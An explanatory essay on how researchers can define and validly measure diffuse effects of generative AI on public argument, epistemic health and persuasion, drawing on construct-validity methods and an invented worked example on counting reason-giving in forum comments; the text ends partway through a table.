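# How to measure diffuse effects of AI on society when there is no agreed metric

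## Why effects spread across society are hard to measure

Some social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are easy to locate. When a hospital adopts a program that suggests diagnoses, its records can show which patients the program was used for and how they fared. Other effects are harder to trace to particular people. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, may be changing how people argue in public, how well a society tells true from false, and what people come to believe. Researchers have no agreed way to measure any of these changes.

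Norms of public discussion are shared expectations about how to argue, for instance that someone who states a political opinion should give a reason for it. Epistemic health is how well a society forms, checks and corrects its beliefs, though definitions differ. Persuasion happens when a message changes what someone thinks, intends or does. AI's effects on all three are likely to be diffuse, meaning spread over many people, usually small for each of them and with several possible causes. For example, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) assesses that the AI-made false claims it examined lowered trust in public information "at an incremental level". The concern is the combined effect of these increments, each of which may be far too small to notice.

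### Some vocabulary

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people still give reasons in online political discussion. Reason-giving is the concept she wants to measure. A measure is a stated procedure that turns observations into a number meant to represent the concept. For example, two readers might each go through 500 comments and count those that contain a reason. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. If the two readers disagree about a third of the comments, reliability is poor. Construct validity, or validity for short, is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it stands for, and researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence. A measure can be perfectly reliable but hardly valid. For example, a program that counts question marks will return the same total every time, but that total has little to do with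 whether people give reasons.

Exposure is contact with AI or its output, and an effect is whatever that contact changes. Exposure can easily occur without an effect, since a person can read AI-written text all day without changing any of her opinions. The cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure is random assignment, in which chance decides who is exposed. With enough people, the two groups then differ on average only in exposure, so any later difference between them is its effect, apart from chance variation.

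In February 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent said yes, up from 33 percent in 2024. The difference between the two percentages is 16 percentage points, but relative to the 2024 share, the rise is almost half. The survey's margin of error was 1.6 points either way, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 47.4 to 50.6 percent. If Pew drew many samples in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share.

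Many outcomes, such as agreement on a five-point scale, have no natural unit. Researchers often express effects on these outcomes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ on the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared how persuasive humans and large language models, the models behind chatbots, are. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero, although results varied considerably between studies.

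An effect can be hard to measure simply because it is small. Suppose that half of a country's 50 million adults give reasons when they argue about politics, and that AI lowers that share by half a percentage point. That is 250,000 people, but hardly anyone would notice the change among their own acquaintances. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss it too, because groups of that size often differ by two points or more by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, a researcher would need roughly 157,000 people per group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, lists seven experiments on AI's ability to influence people. The largest had 76,977 participants, split among many models and conditions.

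### Four obstacles

Size is a problem that money can partly solve. Four other obstacles are more stubborn.

People disagree about what the concepts mean. Two researchers who agree that AI threatens epistemic health may have different things in mind. One may mean how many citizens believe false claims, and the other whether citizens trust sources that deserve it. A society could improve on one of these and get worse on the other. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) moves the concern from whether content is authentic to whether people can form beliefs securely. This shift is sensible, but an investigator can at least try to check authenticity item by item, while secure belief formation has no unit of measurement. Persuasion sounds simpler, but the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled measured it with six different outcome variables, including changed attitudes, compliance, and how effective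 people judged a message to be.

Often nobody recorded a baseline, the state of the outcome before AI could have affected it. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares two common fears. Investigators tracked online scams and the money lost to them long before chatbots existed, so an increase would be detectable. Knowledge of covert influence operations comes mostly from separate case studies that nobody collected systematically, so there is no earlier level to compare with. Some questions need two baselines. To learn whether fabricated academic papers are eroding trust in science, one would have to know how many unreliable papers journals used to reject or retract and what people used to think of scientific articles. Databases of retractions exist, but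 only the editors and reviewers who rejected papers know about the rejections.

A recorded baseline can also become hard to compare with later results if the survey question changes. In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026, it asked everyone whether they ever use one. The 16-point rise therefore reflects both a change in behaviour and a change in wording. If anything, it probably understates the growth in use, since someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one.

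AI has also reached so many people that few are left to serve as a comparison group. Pew found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 51 percent do not, but the two groups differ in much besides chatbot use. Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50, so comparing users with non-users largely means comparing younger people with older ones. A statistician can adjust for age, but adjusting for temperament is harder. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots, with worries about privacy and accuracy close behind. People who distrust a chatbot's accuracy may well treat other information differently too.

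Non-users are also exposed to AI. In the same survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Even if every chatbot user is among them, 11 percent of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is at least a fifth of all non-users. The rest encounter AI-written text on the open web, where Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on one page in ten, and they talk to people who use chatbots. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) explains that when treating some people affects the outcomes of others, the standard comparison of treated with untreated people no longer identifies the effect. In the extreme case, if AI lowered the standard of argument equally for users and non-users, the comparison would show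 no effect.

Finally, elections, economic shocks and new rules on social media platforms also change how people argue and what they trust, at the same time as AI does. Lai and colleagues give the example of disaster evacuations, where the outcome can at least be counted because people either leave or stay. In past disasters, some people stayed because the order never reached them, and others because they didn't understand it or couldn't afford to go. A study of whether false AI content kept people at home would have to separate its influence from these other causes. Comparing averages before and after AI arrived isn't enough, because the outcome may already have been changing. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) illustrates this with a case in which results after a system's introduction fall below the earlier trend. The estimated effect is negative, but someone comparing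 only the two averages could easily miss it.

These obstacles leave much room for disagreement, as the debate over the 2024 elections shows. Many commentators had predicted that AI would do great damage. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and argue that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional influences on voters outweighed AI. Their review is a good reason to doubt a large, sudden effect, but a much weaker reason to doubt a small one that builds up over years, which ordinary election research would have the most trouble detecting. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, argue that nobody can assess AI's implications for democracy in isolation from the companies, rules and institutions around it. If they are right, AI may have no single effect to measure, because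 the same chatbot could have different effects in different settings.

### What researchers have measured

In the Carnegie paper, published in January 2025, Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 that discussed harms of generative AI to the information environment, thirty of them from 2024 alone. Just over a third raised the concern that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact. These nine tested whether people could tell AI content from human content, asked how much people trusted their own ability to do so, or examined whether exposure to AI content affected memory. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics and media. Two other publications proposed ways to measure impact across a society, such as tracking levels of trust over time.

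A laboratory experiment lets the researcher control the exposure and assign it at random. But a single session cannot reproduce the repeated exposure, competing sources, and conversations with friends through which a diffuse effect presumably works.

The review prepared the ground for a workshop of sixteen investigators and researchers, who tried to design measurements for seven areas of concern, including scams, elections and health care. They arrived at four questions that any such study has to answer:

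- How can it reliably detect that AI produced a piece of content?
- What is the baseline?
- Is the system under study fairly controlled, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else influences the system, and how will the study account for it?

Detection was essential in six of the seven areas, and the available methods varied in reliability. The third question accounts for much of the difference between tractable and intractable cases. A hospital can record each use of AI and follow the patients. For a democracy, Lai and colleagues suggest measuring something narrower, such as how many people failed to vote because AI-generated content gave them wrong information. That number is useful, but it covers only a small part of the health of a democracy, and the four questions don't help a researcher decide how much of the original concern the narrower measure still captures.

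The count of nine in 86 stops at 2024. Later reviews don't update it because they cover different questions, but their findings are similar. *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* (Voytiv and Svahn, 2026), a review for the Swedish Media Authority of work published between June 2022 and June 2025, found mostly technical studies, typically experimental and most often about Twitter/X, with large gaps in research on how people behave in everyday settings. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues, 2026) included only 15 empirical studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that experiments have found substantial changes in belief, but that there is limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective than manipulation by humans.

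Field studies have begun to appear, though. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found bursts of suspected AI-generated reviews around sudden changes in the supply of AI, and presents this as causal evidence that AI is changing what gets written. The bursts alone do not show whether the extra reviews changed what customers believed.

### Convenient measures

Because of these difficulties, researchers tend to use convenient measures, which are chosen because their data are available. A convenient measure may be valid, but nobody has checked whether it captures the concept.

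Researchers come to use proxy measures because of access, cost and precedent. They may treat a platform whose posts they can download as representative of public discussion as a whole, which may partly explain why Twitter/X features so heavily in the Swedish review. A computer can count words in a million comments for almost nothing, while human readers must be paid. A scale that earlier papers used needs little defence and makes results look comparable. A well-known example from persuasion research is perceived message effectiveness, for which people rate how convincing a message is. Hölbling and colleagues note that researchers often treat this rating as a stand-in for real influence, which it may overstate. They used it only where a study offered no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour.

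How easily a harm can be studied affects how much attention it gets. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a policy process that relies purely on evidence will neglect some harms simply because they are difficult to study, and that standardised, portable measures are often poor proxies for real-world effects. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of AI's harms in computing education, notes that some harms in its field may look prominent because researchers happened to study them, and that a lack of evidence for a harm doesn't show that it is absent.

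The easiest approach for the researcher interested in reason-giving is to download a million political comments from before chatbots and a million from after, and count those that contain the word "because". Suppose the share rises from 11.0 to 11.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the rise of about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. This is a precise estimate of the change in the word's use, but the word is an unreliable sign of reason-giving. The count includes "you only say that because you're an idiot" and misses "rents went up after the last cap, so I'm voting no". If people have started to let chatbots tidy their comments, the word could also become more common even though nobody reasons more than before. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that, for causal claims, even millions of data points make an estimate credible only under assumptions that link the data to the question.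 Here, ten million more comments would narrow the interval further without showing whether people give reasons more often.

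## Defining the outcome before choosing a measure

The researcher who counted "because" never wrote down what she meant by a norm of giving reasons, so she had no standard for deciding whether the word was a good sign of it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find the same gap in much research on AI systems, where people tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype, came with only a loose definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers involved had to rely on their own understanding, and they could easily disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

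### From an idea to a number

Wallach and colleagues recommend separating four levels, which they adapt slightly from Adcock and Collier's scheme for political science in *Measurement Validity* (2001).

The first level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a term. For example, giving a reason can mean citing evidence, explaining how a policy would affect you, appealing to a principle or answering the other side's argument. A norm can be what most people do, or what they think people should do.

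At the second level, the researcher narrows this range to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things she can observe. This definition includes indicators, which are variables that record those observations, and a rule for combining them. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, then draw on earlier research for linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each indicator counts how often one pattern occurs in a text, and their sum is the extent of demeaning text.

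The third level, the measurement instrument, covers the procedures and materials for getting the numbers, including who will do the counting. For demeaning text, the researcher might hire linguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers, and she would have to write them guidelines with examples and counterexamples. When they apply the guidelines to actual texts, they produce the fourth level, the measurements. For reason-giving, these might be yes-or-no labels on 2,000 comments, from which she calculates that 41 percent contain a reason.

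Separating the definition from the measure helps when people object to the 41 percent. One critic may complain that the annotators missed reasons phrased as sarcasm, and another that personal anecdotes should never have counted. Better training would address the first objection but not the second, which is about the definition. Adcock and Collier urge researchers to keep disputes about measurement apart from disputes about concepts. If the concept stays vague, the same measure can be valid for one of its meanings and invalid for another, and testing the measure (the subject of the next section) will give no clear answer.

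In practice, researchers go back and forth between the levels. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility will often force changes to the definition. Such changes are reasonable, but they also let researchers redefine the outcome to suit a convenient measure. For example, a researcher who can't afford a survey may quietly redefine a norm as whatever people post. She can guard against this by recording each change and the reason for it. When a definition comes from exploring data, Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, also recommend exploring one sample and then applying the refined definition to another. Otherwise she may build the quirks of the first sample into her concept.

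### What a norm consists of

The word "norm" needs to be defined as carefully as the word "reason". In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri points out that a common behaviour need not be a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever anyone else did. People follow a social norm because of what they believe about others. They expect enough other people to follow it, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and they think enough other people believe it should be followed, which she calls a normative expectation. Her full definition also requires that people know the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation, and that they prefer to follow it on condition that they hold these expectations.

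A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly complies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would then have to repay. They knew the norm of reciprocity and went to great trouble to avoid situations in which it applied. Similarly, someone who knows that a forum's members expect reasons, but has no time to write them, may stop posting there.

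Finding out whether the norm of giving reasons has changed therefore requires at least three observations: how often people give reasons, how often they expect others to, and how many others they think approve of doing so. The last two require asking people. To study child marriage, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, suggest asking a father how many out of 100 young married women in his community married before 18, and how many out of 100 older men think early marriage is good. A survey in *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* asked similar questions about latrines, using ten villagers instead of 100. For reason-giving, the questions could be "Out of 10 people who comment on politics here, how many give a reason for their opinion?" and "Out of 10, how many think that people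 should?"

The researcher should ask separately whether the respondent herself thinks people should give reasons, because people often misjudge each other's views. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, described by Bicchieri and colleagues, a proposer dividing ten dollars with a responder could split the money equally, keep eight dollars, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. If the responder rejected the result, neither got anything. Proposers also guessed how many responders considered each option fair, and earned a dollar for every correct guess. On average they thought 79 percent would call the coin flip fair, but only 52 percent did. Even so, proposers who expected more approval for the coin flip were more likely to choose it, so a survey that asked people only for their own opinions would have missed a belief that was associated with their behaviour.

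Suppose that before chatbots, 40 percent of political comments on a forum gave a reason. A few years later, people draft a fifth of their comments with AI, and 90 percent of those give a reason because chatbots readily supply them. The other comments stay at 40 percent, so the overall share rises to 50 percent. But if users still say that about four in ten commenters give reasons and that six in ten think one should, neither expectation has moved, and there is no sign of a change in the norm despite the large change in the text.

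The text is also suspect here, since a person may post reasons simply because a chatbot included them in the draft. Bicchieri notes that following a social norm often requires some sacrifice. Writing out a reason takes effort, but a chatbot removes most of it. The person's expectations could also change later, in either direction. Seeing more reasoned comments might convince them that people here take argument seriously, or they might assume that a machine wrote the comments and stop expecting reasons from anyone. We cannot distinguish these cases only by counting how often reasons appear in the text.

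Even together, the three observations don't show whether people's expectations influence what they do, which is part of Bicchieri's definition. To test this, Bicchieri and colleagues recommend changing the expectations and seeing whether behaviour changes too. A researcher could show some participants a discussion in which eight of ten commenters give reasons, show others one in which two do, and ask everyone to write a comment. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* argues that it is an overstatement to say experiments in this tradition measure social norms, and that they instead offer a finer understanding of how beliefs about norms, behaviour and preferences are related. It is therefore safer to report the frequency and each expectation separately than to claim, for example, that "the norm weakened by 12 percent".

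### What the definition has to fix

A working definition might start with the rule that people who state a political opinion should give reasons for it. This rule would be a norm among people who comment on politics on a given forum to the extent that they know it, expect most others to follow it, believe most others think people should follow it, and would follow it less if they stopped believing these things.

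This still leaves several decisions, which the researcher should write down before she looks at results:

- Whom and what does the claim cover? She might choose all public comments in the forum's political threads, and all adults who read or posted there in the past month.
- Which period does it cover? She might compare 2021, before ChatGPT, with 2026.
- What is the comparison? She could compare the forum with its own past, or with a similar forum that bans AI-drafted comments.
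- Is the claim about individuals or about the forum as a whole?
- What counts as a reason? She might include any statement that the writer offers in support of an opinion, whether a fact, a principle or a personal experience, and whether or not it is convincing. "Rents went up after the last cap, so I'm voting no" would count. An insult that contains "because" would not, and neither would a link without a word of explanation.
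- Which results would show no effect? She might decide that a change of less than three percentage points in the share of comments, or of less than half a person in ten in either expectation, is too small to matter.

The choice of population can change what a measurement means, even with the same instrument. Wallach and colleagues explain that a language model's output from typical use shows how much demeaning language an ordinary user is likely to encounter, while output from people trying to provoke the system is more helpful for designing safeguards.

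The choice between measuring individuals and measuring the whole forum matters because the forum's overall figures can change even if no one writes differently. Suppose half of 1,000 commenters give reasons in 80 percent of their comments and the other half in 20 percent, and that everyone posts equally often. The overall share is 50 percent. If half of the first group leaves, it falls to 40 percent, although everyone who remains writes as before. Someone worried about the quality of public debate may find this as alarming as a change in people's habits, but it calls for a different explanation.

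When the researcher writes down the period she wants to study, she may find that she lacks a baseline. The forum's comments from 2021 may survive in an archive, but probably nobody asked its users that year what they expected of one another, so she can track those expectations only from her first survey onwards.

The decision about null results is the easiest to skip. Without it, almost any outcome can look like evidence of an effect. If reasons become rarer, the researcher can say AI has made people lazy, and if they become more common, she can say AI has filled the forum with machine-made argument. With the limits above, she can report no meaningful change in the share of comments with a reason if the whole confidence interval for the change lies between minus three and plus three points. An interval from minus one to plus six would be inconclusive. If the share rises by well over three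 points while both expectations stay within their limits, she has found a change in the text but no meaningful change in the expectations behind the norm.

### Describing a change and judging it

The definition above counts bad reasons along with good ones, because if annotators had to decide which reasons were good, their own politics would influence the count. A supporter and an opponent of rent control would probably differ on whether "rents went up after the last cap" is a good reason to vote no. The count therefore doesn't measure the quality of argument, which is what people who worry about reason-giving care about. But it is better to establish first whether people give more reasons, and then to argue about whether the change is welcome.

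An increase in how often people give reasons for their claims could be harmful, because a chatbot can provide three fluent reasons for a false claim, and a reader may find it harder to dismiss than a bare assertion. A decrease could be harmless if people have merely stopped explaining themselves to trolls. Describing a change is never completely separate from judging it, since someone has to think reason-giving is important enough to study. But a researcher can be open about that interest and still describe the change in terms that people with different values could check.

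### Concepts that people will always dispute

For some concepts, even a careful description is controversial. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that the proper use of certain concepts, such as art, social justice and democracy, "inevitably involves endless disputes". People usually call something democratic as praise, but democracy has several parts, and they rank them differently. Some put the power of a majority to choose and remove governments first, others equal access to political office, and others the continuous participation of citizens. New circumstances can also change what counts as a democratic achievement. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use.

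Gallie compared this to a bowling championship without points or judges. Each team has its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and the title belongs to whoever plays the game best. The supporters can give each other good arguments without settling who plays best. Gallie remarked that a quantitative scoring system would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate in such a championship; awarding points for speed, for example, would give the title to the fast bowlers.

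Defining a social measure can mean taking a side in a dispute. Anyone who publishes a percentage for "reason-giving" has decided what counts as a reason, and most readers will never look up the coding rules. Someone who values evidence may want to exclude "my mother waited nine hours in hospital", while someone who values broad participation may see it as what a debate on health care needs. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, gives a similar example. Hate speech can mean speech that promotes violence, or speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A platform could do well on the first definition and badly on the second, so whoever chooses between them settles a political dispute without telling readers.

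Defining an outcome means taking a side, and leaving the definition unwritten doesn't avoid this. The annotators, or the engineers who build a classifier, then choose one themselves, and outsiders have to infer it from the instrument. If the definition is written in plain words, a critic can point to the sentence she rejects and propose another.

Researchers can then measure the outcome under each rival definition and compare the results. Dell and Rambachan explain that high costs used to limit researchers to a single inherited proxy, which they had to defend. AI has made it cheap to build many measures of the same concept, although the definitions still have to come from theory and knowledge of the subject. Our researcher could count comments that offer any support for an opinion, comments whose support another person could check, and comments that answer an opponent's argument. If the first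 count rose while the others stayed flat, people who disagree about what a reason is could still agree on what had happened. Gallie thought that rival uses of a contested concept have lasting value as criticism of one's own use, and that recognising this might improve the argument.

This reply only partly solves the problem, because someone still chooses which rival definitions to measure and which result to put in the title. Measuring them side by side also assumes that the parties are arguing about the same thing. Gallie tried to distinguish contested concepts from merely confused ones with two further conditions. The parties must draw on a common model, as rival democrats draw on a long tradition of revolt against inequality, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain what that model achieved. It is unclear whether epistemic health, whose rival definitions a later section compares,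 has such a model. If it doesn't, some of the dispute may come from using one name for several things, and it would be clearer to name and measure each separately.

### Who takes part in the definition

Wallach and colleagues want policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities to help decide what a concept should include. People without technical training can discuss a written definition much more easily than they can inspect a classifier. They may also notice what researchers miss. In the example of demeaning text, they might point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". People who first hear of the definition when it is nearly finished may feel excluded, even if the researcher then asks for their opinion.

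The existing style of argument suits the forum's regular commenters and moderators, so a researcher defining reason-giving should ask other people as well. People who read without posting, or who have left, may have a different idea of what the forum treats as a reason. Those who write in a second language may insist that an argument is still their own if they thought of it and a chatbot phrased it. If the researcher agrees, she will count such comments but label them separately where she can identify them.

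Consultation is unlikely to end in agreement, especially if Gallie is right about contested concepts. The researcher will have to choose a main definition and should publish the serious alternatives, along with the names and interests of the people who proposed them. A company that sells a writing assistant, for instance, has an interest in a definition that counts every reason its product supplies.

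## Testing whether a measure captures the concept

Once the researcher has settled what counts as a reason, she can test how well a particular measure captures it. There is no perfect record of which comments contain reasons to compare her numbers with, so she has to rely on indirect evidence. Much of this evidence consists of correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 1, two measures rise and fall in exact proportion, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship.

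### Kinds of evidence

**Face validity** means that a measure looks reasonable to people who know the subject. Counting "because" looks more reasonable than counting question marks. But a valid measure may not look reasonable at first. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, points out that an expanding column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat. People came to trust the thermometer because its readings agreed with what they felt, different observers got the same result, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually they trusted it more than touch, the original standard.

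**Content validity** means that a measure covers the whole concept. Our researcher's definition includes facts, principles and personal experiences. If she trains a program only on comments that cite statistics, it may miss comments like "my mother waited nine hours in hospital". Cronbach and Meehl recommend defining the full range of relevant material and sampling from it systematically. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats this as a precondition for the statistical tests, since correlations mean little if the concept is incoherent.

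**Convergent validity** means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same concept. The researcher could ask experts to score a few hundred comments for their use of reasons and check whether her program's scores correlate with theirs.

A measure has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't correlate too closely with measures of something else. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) discusses R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a test of social intelligence. The test's section on sense of humour correlated 0.30 with its section on remembering names and faces, but 0.40 with the vocabulary section of a test of general mental ability. If social intelligence were a separate ability, one would expect its parts to correlate more closely with each other than with vocabulary.

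**Known-groups validity** means that a measure separates groups that should differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which its designers tested by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some members presumably dislike their church and some outsiders admire it.

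A measure has **predictive validity** if it predicts a later outcome. An employer may use a block test if it predicts how well applicants will work, even though the employer doesn't care about their skill with blocks. A measure of reason-giving might predict which comments will get replies that address the argument instead of insulting the writer.

### A network of expectations

No single piece of evidence is enough to show that a measure captures its concept, because most findings have several explanations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary Test X, which supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This is consistent with the test measuring anxiety, but also with it measuring academic ambition, since ambitious students would take the news badly.

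With further findings, anxiety explains the results much better than ambition does. Scores on Test X correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. The scores have negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims, although one might expect a test of ambition to correlate with both.

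Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relationships a nomological network. These relationships can link concepts to each other, concepts to observations, and observations to each other. Some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. A network for reason-giving might include the expectations that people give more reasons on forums that require them, that readers of a reasoned comment can say why its author holds the opinion, and that long comments contain more reasons than short ones, though many long comments contain none.

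When an expectation fails, it can be hard to tell what went wrong. If two measures of the same concept don't correlate, either of them may be bad, or the concept may be badly formulated. Dell and Rambachan add that where theory is weak, the failure may reflect badly on the theory more than on the measure. This is a serious limitation for diffuse effects of AI, about which theory is often weak. (For some indices, theory doesn't even require the parts to correlate, as the section on epistemic health explains.)

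People also have to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second psychologist that a test is valid and the first that it isn't.

These tests usually show how much a measure reflects its concept, rather than giving a yes or no. Cronbach and Meehl show how two correlations can put rough limits on that amount. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and we define creativity as independent of knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in scores that the two have in common, so at least 16 percent of the variation has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84 percent reflects it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires some creativity,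 a tentative lower limit for the creative share is 36 percent.

Researchers often cite this paper without doing what it recommends. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a nomological network, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Why agreement can prove little

Every score depends partly on the concept and partly on the method of collecting it. To separate the two, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two concepts by at least two methods each, and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is their word for the concept). One of their examples comes from a 1937 study by Anderson, who measured the drives of laboratory animals with an obstruction box and an activity wheel:

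| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (0.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | 0.54 | not reported | | |
| Hunger, wheel | 0.48 | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | (0.92) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske check four things:

- Measures of the same concept by different methods should correlate well above zero. The correlation is 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst.
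- These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither a concept nor a method, which are 0.31 and 0.35. Hunger passes and thirst fails.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method, which are 0.54 in the box and 0.87 in the wheel. Both drives fail.
- The concepts should be related in a similar pattern whichever method one uses. Checking this takes at least three concepts. In Anderson's fuller data, which include sex drive, the most closely related pair is thirst and sex in the box, but hunger and thirst in the wheel.

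Hunger and thirst scores from the wheel correlate with each other about as highly as each does with itself on a second test. The box data suggest that the wheel scores largely reflect something about the wheel, perhaps how much an animal likes to run. Without the box data, someone might conclude that the two drives are almost the same. In most of the studies they collected, Campbell and Fiske found that the method accounted for more of the variation than the concept did.

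"Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between measures of the same concept that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Suppose a researcher asks an LLM to rate how much reasoning comments contain, then asks again in different words. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9, she has learned that the ratings are fairly stable. But if the model gives fluent prose high ratings whether or not it contains reasoning, it will probably do so both times.

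Checking one model's ratings against those of a second company's model may not help much. Dell and Rambachan warn that models often have similar designs, training data and prompts, so their errors may be correlated and their agreement may reflect a shared bias. Such a bias would be especially damaging in a study of AI's effects. Chatbots make comments more fluent, so if both models rate fluent comments as better reasoned, their ratings would rise after chatbots arrived even if reasoning had not improved.

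Comparing the model with human experts is more informative, particularly if both also rate a different concept, such as civility. The model's scores for reasons should correlate more highly with the experts' scores for reasons than with its own scores for civility. Researchers rarely test this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that convergent validity was by far the most common kind of evidence in its sample, and often the only one.

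### From a network to a range of results

When several measures look plausible but give different answers, the nomological network can be turned into a formal test. Dell and Rambachan (2026) outline how to do this in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They use partial identification, an idea from econometrics, where data and assumptions sometimes narrow an answer to a range rather than a single number.

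The researcher begins with a menu of candidate measures. Each candidate is a function m that turns the same raw material X, here the full text of the comments, into scores m(X). She then writes down what the network implies about any good measure. Dell and Rambachan give three typical restrictions:

- Convergent validity: Corr(m(X), Z | Q) ≥ c
- Discriminant validity: |Corr(m(X), W | Q)| ≤ d
- Known-groups validity: (E[m(X) | G = 1] − E[m(X) | G = 0]) / σ ≥ δ

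Corr is a correlation. Z is something that should be related to the concept, such as expert coding, and W is something that should be distinct from it. The bars around the second correlation mean that its sign is ignored, since a strong negative correlation would be as troubling as a strong positive one. Q stands for any characteristics the researcher wants to hold constant, such as the topic of the discussion. In the third restriction, E is an average, G indicates which of two groups a comment belongs to, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The researcher chooses the thresholds c, d and δ, and can use several restrictions of each type, each with its own threshold.

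The candidate measures that satisfy every restriction form the admissible set. For each measure m in the set, she calculates her target quantity, β(m), which here is the change in reason-giving after AI arrived. She expresses each change in standard deviations of its measure so that the changes are on a common scale, then reports the range from the lowest β(m) to the highest.

Dell and Rambachan also recommend reporting the slack, which is how far each measure is from each threshold. A correlation of 0.55 where the minimum is 0.50 has a slack of +0.05. Readers can then see which restrictions exclude which measures, and how far a threshold would have to move to change the outcome.

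### Five measures of reason-giving

All the numbers in this example are invented. Our researcher has five candidate measures for the political comments on her forum. She can count words like "because", use a classifier (a program trained on comments that people labelled), ask an LLM to rate how far each comment supports its opinions, measure comment length, or use an existing civility score. All five measure only what people write, not the expectations behind the norm.

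She sets three tests. A measure must correlate at least 0.5 with expert coding. Its correlation with comment length must be between -0.3 and 0.3, so that she doesn't mistake wordiness for reasoning. And comments on a forum devoted to careful deliberation must score at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than comments in a general chat.

| Measure | Correlation with experts (at least 0.5) | Correlation with length (at most 0.3) | Gap between forums, in SD (at least 0.3) | Passes all three | Change after AI, in SD |
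|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "because" | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | no | +0.20 |
| Trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 | yes | −0.05 |
| LLM rating | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes | +0.08 |
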